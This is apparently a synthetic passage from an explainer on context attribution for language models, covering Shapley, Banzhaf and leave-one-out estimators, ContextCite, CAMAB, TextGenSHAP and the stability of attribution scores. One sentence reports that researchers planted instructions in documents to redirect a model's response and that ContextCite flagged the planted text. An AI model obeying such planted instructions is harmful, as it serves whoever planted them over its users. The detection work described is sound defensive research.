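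That decline is consistent with stability, but the condition covers all orders, and it may not hold for longer prompts or other models. The algorithm also had to estimate only the scores of irrelevant passages, and no two passages stated the same fact. The result is mainly theoretical for now, and Liaw and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the 12 passages directly might have been faster.

### Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP

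Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values by averaging marginal contributions over randomly drawn orders instead of all possible orders. In the bridge example, if the first random order is E, A, C, B, D, the value rises from 0 to 2 with E, to 6 with A, and to 10 with C. The marginal contributions are therefore 2 for E, 4 each for A and C, and 0 for B and D. The value after adding one document is also the value before adding the next, so one order gives a marginal contribution for every document.

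The contributions from each order add up to 10, so the estimates always have the right total. *Antithetic sampling* pairs each order with its reverse, so a document that joins late in one joins early in the other. Here the reverse order is D, B, C, A, E, which gives 6 to B and 4 to C. Averaging the two orders gives 2 for A, 3 for B, 4 for C, 0 for D and 1 for E, using ten calls. The exact values are 2.67, 2.67, 4, 0 and 0.67. Halving the typical error takes about four times as many orders, as with any average of random samples.

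KernelSHAP gets the same values from a regression. It looks for a base value β₀ and one score βᵢ per source such that adding up the scores of the sources in S predicts v(S) as well as possible. The squared error for each subset has the weight

W(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of the same size as S. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full sets. In practice, this means the predictions must match v exactly for those two sets, which again gives the scores the right total.

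With five documents, each subset of one or four documents has a weight of 0.2, and each subset of two or three has a weight of 0.067. Fitting the regression to all 32 subsets gives the exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP instead draws a limited number of subsets, with probabilities proportional to these weights, and fits the regression to that sample.

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compared how quickly such methods approach the exact values. KernelSHAP with antithetic sampling, which pairs each subset with its complement, was fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 inputs. On a dataset with 280 inputs, the fastest methods estimated each input separately and used more calls on inputs whose contributions varied. The researchers think this worked because many of the inputs hardly mattered. Adding 100 irrelevant inputs to the smallest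 dataset produced the same pattern.

These tests used decision-tree models on tables of data, so they are only a rough guide to language models. But a long prompt also contains many sentences that have no effect on the response, which suggests that adaptive sampling could save calls there too.

### ContextCite's sparse regression

ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, also fits a regression to ablations, but it weights all subsets equally and assumes that few sources matter. Each source, usually a sentence, has a 50% chance of being kept in any ablation. The regression predicts the *logit*, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the original response, and each source's coefficient is its score.

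A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes it awkward to predict with a sum. The logit has no such limits. For small probabilities it is almost the same as the log-probability, but the two differ when the response is nearly certain. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.1 to the log-probability but 2.4 to the logit. ContextCite's scores are therefore not directly comparable with scores from the log-probability.

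The penalty that sets most of the weights to zero lets ContextCite use fewer ablations than there are sources. An ordinary regression needs at least 99 ablations to determine the weights for 98 sentences, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues show an example of that size in which 32 were enough. In theory, the number needed grows in proportion to k log d, where d is the number of sources and k is the number that affect the response. Adding irrelevant sentences to a long prompt therefore requires few extra ablations, whereas leave-one-out needs another call for each added sentence.

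With only 32 ablations, ContextCite generally matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on two tests. The first test removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of a statement fell. The second created new random ablations, added up the scores of the remaining sentences in each, and checked whether these sums ranked the ablations in the same order as the statement's actual probability. Both tests used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for question answering and one for summarising news, with responses from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini.

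The second test favours ContextCite because it measures how well the scores predict the effects of the same kind of ablation used to compute them. The first test is more independent, and ContextCite also did better than KernelSHAP on it, especially with few ablations.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also planted instructions in documents to change the model's response. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score in more than 95% of cases. A sparse method suits this kind of problem because one source has a large effect that no other source can replace.

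### Why the regression gives Banzhaf values

An ordinary regression on such ablations, without the penalty, estimates Banzhaf values instead of Shapley values. Each source stays or goes independently of the others with equal probability. The best weight for source i is therefore the average value of the ablations that contain it minus the average value of those that don't. Every subset of the other sources is equally likely in both groups, so

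weight of i = the average of v(S and i) − v(S) over all subsets S of the other sources.

This is the definition of the Banzhaf value. For the opening year, only A, B and E matter:

| Other documents present | A adds |
|---|---|
| none | 6 |
| E | 4 |
| B | 0 |
| B and E | 0 |
| Average | 2.5 |

B also gets 2.5. E adds 2 when neither A nor B is present and nothing in the other three cases, so it gets 0.5. The three values add up to 5.5, whereas the Shapley values add up to 6, the joint value of the documents.

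ContextCite's scores differ somewhat from the Banzhaf values of v because it predicts the logit and its penalty shrinks the weights towards zero. Otherwise, the same reasoning applies to ContextCite.

The regression's base value for the opening year is 2, so it predicts 2 for an empty context, where the true value is 0. For the full prompt, it predicts 7.5, and the true value is 6. It also predicts that deleting A will lower the value by 2.5, but the deletion has no effect. No sum of separate scores can make better predictions on average across the eight subsets. The errors come from the overlap between the documents, so more ablations would not remove them.

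With two copies and no other source of the year, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are equal, but they diverge as the number of copies grows. A copy adds something only when all the others are absent, which soon becomes very unlikely in random ablations that keep half of the sources. The table leaves out E and applies when each copy states the year in full.

| Documents stating the year | Shapley value of each | Banzhaf value of each | Chance that at least one of 32 ablations has no copy |
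|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | over 99% |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | over 99% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 87% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.19 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 3% |

With ten copies, ContextCite will probably never test a prompt without the year, so its scores can't show that the response depends on that fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect their method may fail when many sources contain the same information, and they suggest setting aside a few ablations to check the regression's predictions. That check would usually miss this failure, because the ablations set aside would almost always contain a copy too.

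Permutation sampling avoids the problem because every order starts from an empty context, so it always records what the first copy adds. Keeping fewer sources in each ablation also helps. If each source has only a 10% chance of staying, all nine other copies are absent 39% of the time, and each copy scores about 2.3. The ten scores then add up to about 23 instead of 6, so they are useful for finding relevant sources but not for dividing credit.

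### Choosing ablations adaptively

ContextCite chooses all its ablations in advance. CAMAB, the method introduced in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025), uses the result of each ablation to choose the next one. It keeps an estimate of each source's weight and of its uncertainty. In each round, it draws a plausible set of weights at random, runs the model with only the sources whose drawn weights are positive, and updates its estimates. A source with an uncertain weight is sometimes kept and sometimes removed, so the method continues to gather evidence about it. The final weight estimates are the scores.

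In tests with Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 examples from each of three datasets, CAMAB reportedly matched or beat other methods with up to 30% fewer calls. With 40 calls on HotpotQA, removing the five highest-scoring sentences lowered the average log-probability per token by 0.717 for CAMAB, 0.648 for a SHAP method and 0.632 for ContextCite. On news summaries, CAMAB and SHAP were nearly equal on most measures. On 200 HotpotQA questions, annotators had marked CAMAB's top sentence as evidence in 78% of cases, compared with 68% for SHAP's.

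Part of CAMAB's lead over ContextCite may come from the value function, since ContextCite predicted logits while the other two methods used log-probabilities. CAMAB's scores are also harder to interpret. Unlike Shapley and Banzhaf values, they are not averages over a fixed set of subsets, since CAMAB chooses which inputs to ablate based on earlier results. If inputs A and B both look useful early on, it will tend to keep both in the prompt and may rarely test a prompt without either.

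Pan and colleagues argue that the method captures such dependencies through a table of which sources it has tested together. But the method updates that table using only the choice of sources, not the value that the model returned, so the table reflects interactions at most indirectly, through their effect on later choices. The researchers say that SHAP and ContextCite may give better results when the number of calls is not tightly limited.

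### Making each run cheaper

Making each run faster also saves time. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) does this for Shapley values when the model writes a new answer after every ablation. It treats the possible answers as candidates in an election and measures how much each source raises the probability of an answer.

TextGenSHAP first scores whole documents, then scores sentences and words only in the documents that pass a threshold. It also stores every answer the model has generated so far. After each new ablation, a single model pass checks whether the model would generate one of the stored answers again. The model generates a new answer token by token only if the check fails. This saves time because most ablations lead to an answer that is already stored.

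The tests used models from the T5 family, ten documents and 100 sampled orders. For the largest model, T5-XXL, word-level scores took 20.3 hours per question with ordinary permutation sampling. Scoring documents first reduced this to 2.0–4.8 hours, depending on the thresholds, and also reusing answers reduced it to 1.1–4.2 hours. For another T5 model, the time to compute document-level scores fell from 5.25 minutes to 8.5 seconds. That model processes each document separately before combining them, so it can process each one once and reuse the result in every ablation. Most current language models don't work this way, because their internal results for one document depend on the documents before it.

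Scoring documents first is safer here than in AttriBoT. Two documents that state the same fact both have positive Shapley values, so a threshold is less likely to discard both. If many documents state the fact, though, each one's value could still fall below the threshold.

Training a second model can move almost all of the computation to an earlier stage. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe FastSHAP, which trains a network to predict Shapley values in a single pass. AT2, by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, applies a similar idea to language models. It uses ablations on training examples to learn how much weight to give each part of the attention mechanism, then scores a new prompt from its attention weights without further ablations. Jevidence does much the same for leave-one-out scores. These methods are useful for explaining many responses from one model. They can also be wrong on prompts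 unlike their training examples, and only new ablations would reveal the errors.

### Models that return only text

Many of these savings depend on access to the model. Scoring a fixed response requires token probabilities for text that the user supplies. Some commercial services return token probabilities, but often only for text that the model has just written.

| Method | Access it needs |
|---|---|
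| Leave-one-out, permutation sampling, KernelSHAP | Probabilities of the fixed response, or new text with a measure of similarity |
| ContextCite and CAMAB as published | Probabilities of the fixed response |
| Caching in AttriBoT | Control over how the model runs |
| Proxy models in AttriBoT | Full access to the proxy, but only the response from the large model |
| AT2 and Jevidence | Attention weights |
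| Sketching | Gradients and higher derivatives |

If a service returns only text, the similarity measures that Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested can replace probabilities. Leave-one-out, permutation sampling and KernelSHAP then work as before, because they need only a number for each subset. A regression like ContextCite's could use the same numbers, but Pan and colleagues leave a text-only version of CAMAB for future work. MaxShapley and BLIP also work with text alone, because MaxShapley uses a model's ratings of the sources and BLIP checks whether the model repeats its answer.

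Text gives much less information per call than a probability does. Suppose the model samples its answers at random and gives the original answer half of the time after one document is removed. Estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 answers, whereas one call would return the probability. Leave-one-out with ten documents would need roughly 1,000 answers instead of 11 calls. Turning off random sampling avoids the repetition, but the single answer from each ablation can stay the same even when its probability has fallen a lot.

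A proxy model is a cheaper option. The commercial model writes the response, and an open model computes how the probability of that response changes as sources are removed. Liu and colleagues found good agreement when the two models came from the same family. An open model from another developer may have learned different facts and may use the documents differently, so its scores would measure its own dependence on the sources, which might differ from that of the model that wrote the answer.

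## How stable the scores are

Two runs of an attribution method on the same prompt can give different scores. The scores can also change when someone corrects a typo in the prompt or retrains the model. Some of these differences come from measurement error, while others accurately reflect how the model behaves.

| What varies | What a test repeats | What the test compares | What unstable scores mean |
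|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled subsets | The estimate, with a new random seed | Scores for the same prompt and model | The estimate needs more model calls |
| Random decoding | The model's answer to each subset | Scores for the same prompt and model | The model's answers vary, and the method has averaged too few of them |
| Harmless edits | The attribution, on an edited prompt | Scores before and after the edit | The model reacts to the edit, or the edit changed the evidence |
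| Retraining | The attribution, on a model trained with a new seed | Scores for the same prompt under each model | The models use the prompt differently |

Leave-one-out scores for a fixed response avoid the first two problems, because the method tests the same deletions each time and the model doesn't generate a new response.

### Sampling different subsets

Once we have chosen the sources and a deterministic value function, each Shapley value is a fixed number. If an estimate changes with the random seed, the change is due to estimation error, not the model.

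In an early test, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, showed how large this error could be for classifiers built on BERT. They estimated the Shapley value of every token in each text with five random seeds and compared the runs in pairs. These are the results for restaurant reviews:

| Estimator | Rank correlation between runs | Tokens shared by the two top fives | Squared error | Seconds per text |
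|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 ablations | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 2 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 ablations | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 3 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 ablations | 0.37 | 2.45 | 0.03 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 ablations | 0.63 | 3.73 | 0.01 | 123 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 0.01 | 184 |

With 25 ablations, the squared error rounded to zero, yet the rankings were almost unrelated. Squared error depends on the size of the scores. If 100 tokens each score about 0.01, two runs can rank them in completely different orders and still have a tiny squared error. (Permutation sampling was slowest because each of its 25 orders needs a model call for every token.)

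Rankings were already clearly less stable at 20 tokens and generally got worse as texts grew longer. Yang and colleagues explain that a longer text contains more words and phrases that could affect the label, so a fixed number of ablations tests each one less often. Stability presumably depends on the number of sources rather than the number of tokens, so ten long documents should be easier to rank than 100 short sentences.

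A low rank correlation can exaggerate how unstable the scores are, because inputs whose true scores are tied or nearly tied are ranked mostly by chance. In the bridge example, sampling more orders brings the scores of A and B closer to their shared value of 8/3, but which one ranks higher is still random. Many words in a review have almost no effect, so their order is also arbitrary. Disagreement about the five most important tokens is stronger evidence of instability. With 200 ablations, two runs agreed on only about one of the five.

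Evidence on language models came later. *TokenSHAP* (2024), which introduced a sampling method for scoring the tokens of a prompt, mentions that scores may vary slightly between runs and leaves their stability to future work. Mohammadi (2024) measured the sampling error in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, a paper since revised to cover current models. The model had to choose between two flights, A and B, and the value function was the log-odds of answering "A". For one question, Mohammadi divided the prompt into ten parts, calculated their exact Shapley values for Qwen 3.8 27B from all 1,024 subsets, and compared them with estimates from random orders. The largest error was 0.21 with 100 orders, 0.071 with 1,000 and 0.025 with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in orders cut the error to about a third, as theory predicts.

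Every exact value also fell within its estimate's 95% interval. This suggests that the spread of a source's marginal contributions across orders is a good guide to the estimate's error, although the check covered only one question.

Estimates can add up to the correct total and still be inaccurate, because even a single order produces that total. In the bridge example, the order E, A, C, B, D produces the correct total but gives B a score of 0.

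Using more orders also doesn't remove every error. With Qwen, the log-odds for an unchanged prompt moved by up to 0.25 depending on which other prompts the computer processed in the same batch. That is larger than the typical effect of most of the small wording changes Mohammadi tested on this model. The other three models had a setting that prevented this variation. Averaging over many subsets should reduce the noise, but a program that stores a wrong value for one subset will reuse it in every order that passes through that subset.

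### Random decoding

Most language models sample each token from the probabilities they compute. This randomness affects v when the model writes a new answer for each subset, as it must if a service returns only text, but not when the response is fixed.

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, study what this randomness does to the Shapley axioms. They define the value of a subset as an average over k answers,

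v(S) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k,

where each d is a number computed from one answer. In their experiment, it is the similarity in meaning between that answer and the answer to the full prompt.

The Shapley formula uses the value of most subsets more than once. With only A and C in the prompt, the value of A alone appears in A's score as the value after A joins, and in C's score as the value before C joins. These two terms normally cancel when we add up the scores. Suppose v is 0.2 with no documents, 0.4 with C alone and 1.0 with both, and that A alone gives 0.6 on the first draw and 0.5 on the second. Then

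score of A = ½ × [(0.6 − 0.2) + (1.0 − 0.4)] = 0.50

score of C = ½ × [(0.4 − 0.2) + (1.0 − 0.5)] = 0.35.

The scores add up to 0.85, but the documents raised the value by only 0.8. Efficiency fails because the two draws for A differ. If the program caches the first draw, 0.6, and reuses it, C scores 0.30 and the total is 0.8.

Naudot and colleagues compare four variants. The last is leave-one-out, and the calls assume one answer per evaluation:

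| Variant | Calls for 10 sources | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley, new draw each time | 10,240 | no | yes | yes |
| Exact Shapley, cached draws | 1,024 | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window of three sources | 64 | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | no | yes | yes |

The guarantees listed for symmetry and the dummy condition are weaker than they seem. Naudot and colleagues prove that a source scores zero if adding it never changes the observed values. But D, which describes a different bridge, would almost never meet that condition, because the answers with and without D are separate random draws and their values usually differ a little. D therefore gets a small positive or negative score, even when the program caches every draw.

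Caching therefore makes the scores consistent with one set of draws, but someone who starts again with an empty cache will get different scores. Averaging more answers per subset (a larger k) reduces the variation. Naudot and colleagues point out that this doesn't restore efficiency exactly, but the gap shrinks as k grows. They also warn that caching can make the model look less random than it is.

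The sliding-window method computes Shapley values among a few neighbouring sources while keeping all the others in the prompt. It then moves the window by one source, repeats the calculation, and averages each source's results over the windows that contain it. A window of one source gives leave-one-out scores, and a window that covers the whole prompt gives the ordinary Shapley values.

In the bridge example, with the documents in order from A to E and a window of two, A scores 2, B scores 1, C scores 4, and D and E score 0. A and B state the same fact, but B is also in a window with C, where it adds nothing because A stays in the prompt. If C were between A and B, no window would contain both copies and both would score 0. So the scores depend on the order of the documents, even if changing the order doesn't change the model's answers.

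Naudot and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini to name a patient's likely disease and treated each symptom in the prompt as a source. They used cosine similarity to compare each method's scores with the uncached exact scores. Across different numbers of symptoms, agreement was most consistent for the cached exact version and fluctuated most for leave-one-out, with a window of three in between. Running time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for the two exact versions and roughly linearly for the other two.

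The cached version performs the same calculation on another set of draws, so its agreement with the reference mainly shows how repeatable the exact scores are. Cosine similarity can also be high when rankings differ. The scores (3, 2) and (2, 3) rank the two sources in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.92.

Chen and Guo checked rankings directly. They asked ChatGPT-5.2 to rate the risk described in companies' annual filings from 0 to 10, treated the text under each heading as one source, and computed the Shapley values 30 times. For each heading, they measured how many places its rank in a single run differed, on average, from its rank by mean score. These are the results for Silicon Valley Bank's last filing before it collapsed:

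| Heading | Mean score | 95% interval | Average difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.04 | 3.92–4.15 | 0.00 |
| Market and liquidity | 2.75 | 2.65–2.85 | 0.00 |
| Operational | 1.02 | 0.94–1.10 | 0.97 |
| Legal, compliance and regulatory | 1.01 | 0.93–1.08 | 0.67 |
| Strategic, reputational and other | 0.96 | 0.89–1.03 | 1.03 |
| General | 0.22 | 0.20–0.25 | 0.00 |

Chen and Guo conclude that rankings are stable when the scores are well separated and fluctuate a little when they are close. This understates the fluctuation among the three middle headings. If their order were random in every run, the expected differences would be 1.00, 0.67 and 1.00, almost exactly the values in the table. The method reliably finds the top two headings and the last one, but can't rank the three between them.

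The intervals are also narrower than the variation a user would see between single runs, because they describe the mean of 30 runs. The interval for operational risks implies that its score had a standard deviation of about 0.2 between runs, so someone who ran the method once could easily get 0.8 or 1.2.

### Harmless edits to the prompt

Mohammadi tested whether the result depends on the prompt's wording, which repeating an unchanged prompt can't show. In the original question, adding the word "only" before the cheaper flight's price raised the probability that Muse Glimmer, a model from Meta, would choose that flight from 0.438 to 0.531. This difference is the word's leave-one-out score. Mohammadi then added "only" to all 1,024 versions of the question produced by combining ten small edits, such as writing "Option" for "Flight" or adding a blank line. The word raised the probability in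 347 versions, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248, so even the sign of its score depended on details that shouldn't matter to the choice.

This is a fault in the model, or at least a surprising property of it. The attribution method measures it correctly, but generalising from one wording would be a mistake.

In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of leave-one-out. They compared two encoder models, BERT and RoBERTa, used as ready-made classifiers, with four decoder models, which generated a label in response to a prompt. The decoders were versions of Qwen and Llama with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of 200 texts from three datasets, the researchers deleted one word at a time and recorded how far the probability of the predicted label fell. They repeated this after 18 kinds of edit, including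 typos, missing words, shuffled words, synonyms, and translation into German and back. This gave 64,800 comparisons.

The *flip rate* is how often the highest-scoring word changed:

| Edit | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| All edits | 0.470 | 0.125 |
| Deleting words | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Shuffling nearby words | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Synonyms or translation and back | 0.027–0.030 | 0.021–0.022 |

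The five highest-scoring words were also more stable for decoders than for encoders. The overlap between the two sets, where 1 means identical, was 0.85 to 0.89 for decoders and about 0.6 for encoders. The difference remained among texts whose predicted label stayed the same, so changed predictions don't explain it.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the decoders are much larger, so the comparison can't separate the effect of model type from the effect of size. Among the decoders, the flip rate fell from about 0.15 at 7 to 8 billion parameters to 0.083 at 70 billion.

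They break ties for the highest score by choosing the leftmost word, which raises another doubt. If a model is so certain that deleting any one word leaves its probability unchanged, every word scores zero and the first word counts as the most important both before and after the edit. The explanation would then look stable but contain no information. They don't report how often this happened, and keeping only the texts with unchanged labels doesn't rule it out.

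Some of the edits weren't harmless either. Deleting up to a fifth of the words can remove the highest-scoring word itself, or one that supplied the same information. In the bridge example, deleting B raises A's leave-one-out score from 0 to 4, so a method that kept A at zero would be wrong. The results for synonyms and translation are a better test of harmless edits, and both kinds of model did well on them. But a flip rate of 3% is surprisingly low for translation, which can replace the most important word, so many texts may have come back almost unchanged.

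The researchers also ran 180 of the BERT comparisons with LIME, which fits a simple model to the results of random ablations. The top word flipped in 74% of cases with LIME and 59% with leave-one-out. They conclude that the instability comes from the encoders, not from leave-one-out. That is plausible, but some of LIME's extra flips probably come from its random sampling. The researchers could have measured this by rerunning LIME on the unedited text.

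### Retraining the model

Two models trained on the same data can be equally accurate and still rely on different words. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a text classifier for each task, changing only the random seed. They kept copies with similar accuracy and explained texts on which all those copies agreed. Explanations were nearly identical when a single first name determined the label. When one class was recognisable only by the absence of that name, each model's explanation for that class correlated at about 0.7 with the average of the others. The differences between real tasks were even larger.

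Loncour and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network without removing any text. The method gives the same result every time for a given model, so the variation came from the models. The results may not carry over to leave-one-out or Shapley scores.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no method can rank every input without ties, be faithful to every model and always give the same ranking after retraining. Suppose retraining can produce two good models, one of which relies more on input 1 and the other on input 2. A ranking that stays the same for both models is wrong about at least one of them, unless it ties the two inputs.

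The same conflict appears in the earlier example of two inputs that always agree, where marginal replacement correctly gives all the credit to whichever input the model copies. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over many trained models, which here would give each input half of the credit. That average reasonably summarizes what models trained on such data tend to use, but it doesn't describe a model that copies only one of the inputs. A developer who needs to explain an answer from one particular model should use that model's own scores and expect them to change when the model changes.

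### Stable scores can be wrong

Leave-one-out gives documents A and B, which are copies, a score of zero. These scores have no sampling error and would stay at zero if a typo were corrected in either document. Yet deleting A and B together lowers the value by 4. Repeating the measurement can't reveal this effect, because leave-one-out never removes both copies at once. A Shapley estimate from 100 random orders would have an error of up to about 0.5 for each document, but it would show that both can matter.

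A program that predicts scores can also be consistent but inaccurate. Yang and colleagues trained a second network to predict Shapley values without any ablations. It returns the same scores for a text every time, but the rank correlation between those scores and careful estimates was only 0.61 on restaurant reviews and 0.42 on the other dataset.

### What to report

A reader needs enough information to tell which differences between scores are real. An invented report for the bridge prompt, based on 100 random orders, might look like this:

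| Document | Shapley estimate | 95% interval | Possible ranks | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0 | 4.0–4.0 | 1 | 4 |
| A | 2.9 | 2.4–3.4 | 2–3 | 0 |
| B | 2.4 | 1.9–2.9 | 2–3 | 0 |
| E | 0.7 | 0.5–0.9 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.0–0.0 | 5 | 0 |

With five documents, the exact calculation would take only 32 calls, so the sampling here is just for illustration. The possible ranks show that the order of A and B is unsettled while the other positions are clear. To find these ranks, a program can repeatedly draw 100 orders at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and rank the documents again after each draw. It then reports the range that contains 95% of each document's ranks. This takes no extra model calls. The leave-one-out column shows that either A or B can be removed on its own with little effect, which the Shapley estimates alone would not show.

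Analysts should report the number of model calls and how many times they repeated the whole measurement. The number of calls matters even when the averages look precise. In Yuan and colleagues' audit of duplicated facts, ContextCite's rankings from 64 and 128 ablations agreed only moderately. If the ranks that matter are still unclear, the analyst can make more calls for the sources involved. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) describes one such procedure, StableSHAP, which keeps sampling until statistical tests settle the top few ranks. In an example from tabular data, the initial 100 samples were enough to settle the top input's rank because its lead was so large.

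Stating what each repeat changed also helps, because new subsets, answers, wordings and models produce different kinds of variation, and a single combined interval would hide which of them caused the spread.

Mohammadi recommends stating the sources, what replaces each missing source, and the scale of the value function. In the flight questions, prices and travel times received 19.1% of the total credit on Qwen when every word was a separate source. With other placeholders or scales, their share stayed between 16.4% and 24.6%. Their share rose when Mohammadi grouped words into larger sources, but the other words still received more than a third of the credit even when they all counted as one source.

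The report should record the order of the documents, since Nematov and colleagues found that the first of two equivalent documents scored higher. Repeating the analysis with the documents shuffled shows how much the order affects the scores. The analyst should keep the original response fixed in at least some of these repeats, so that the scores don't change just because the model worded its answer differently.
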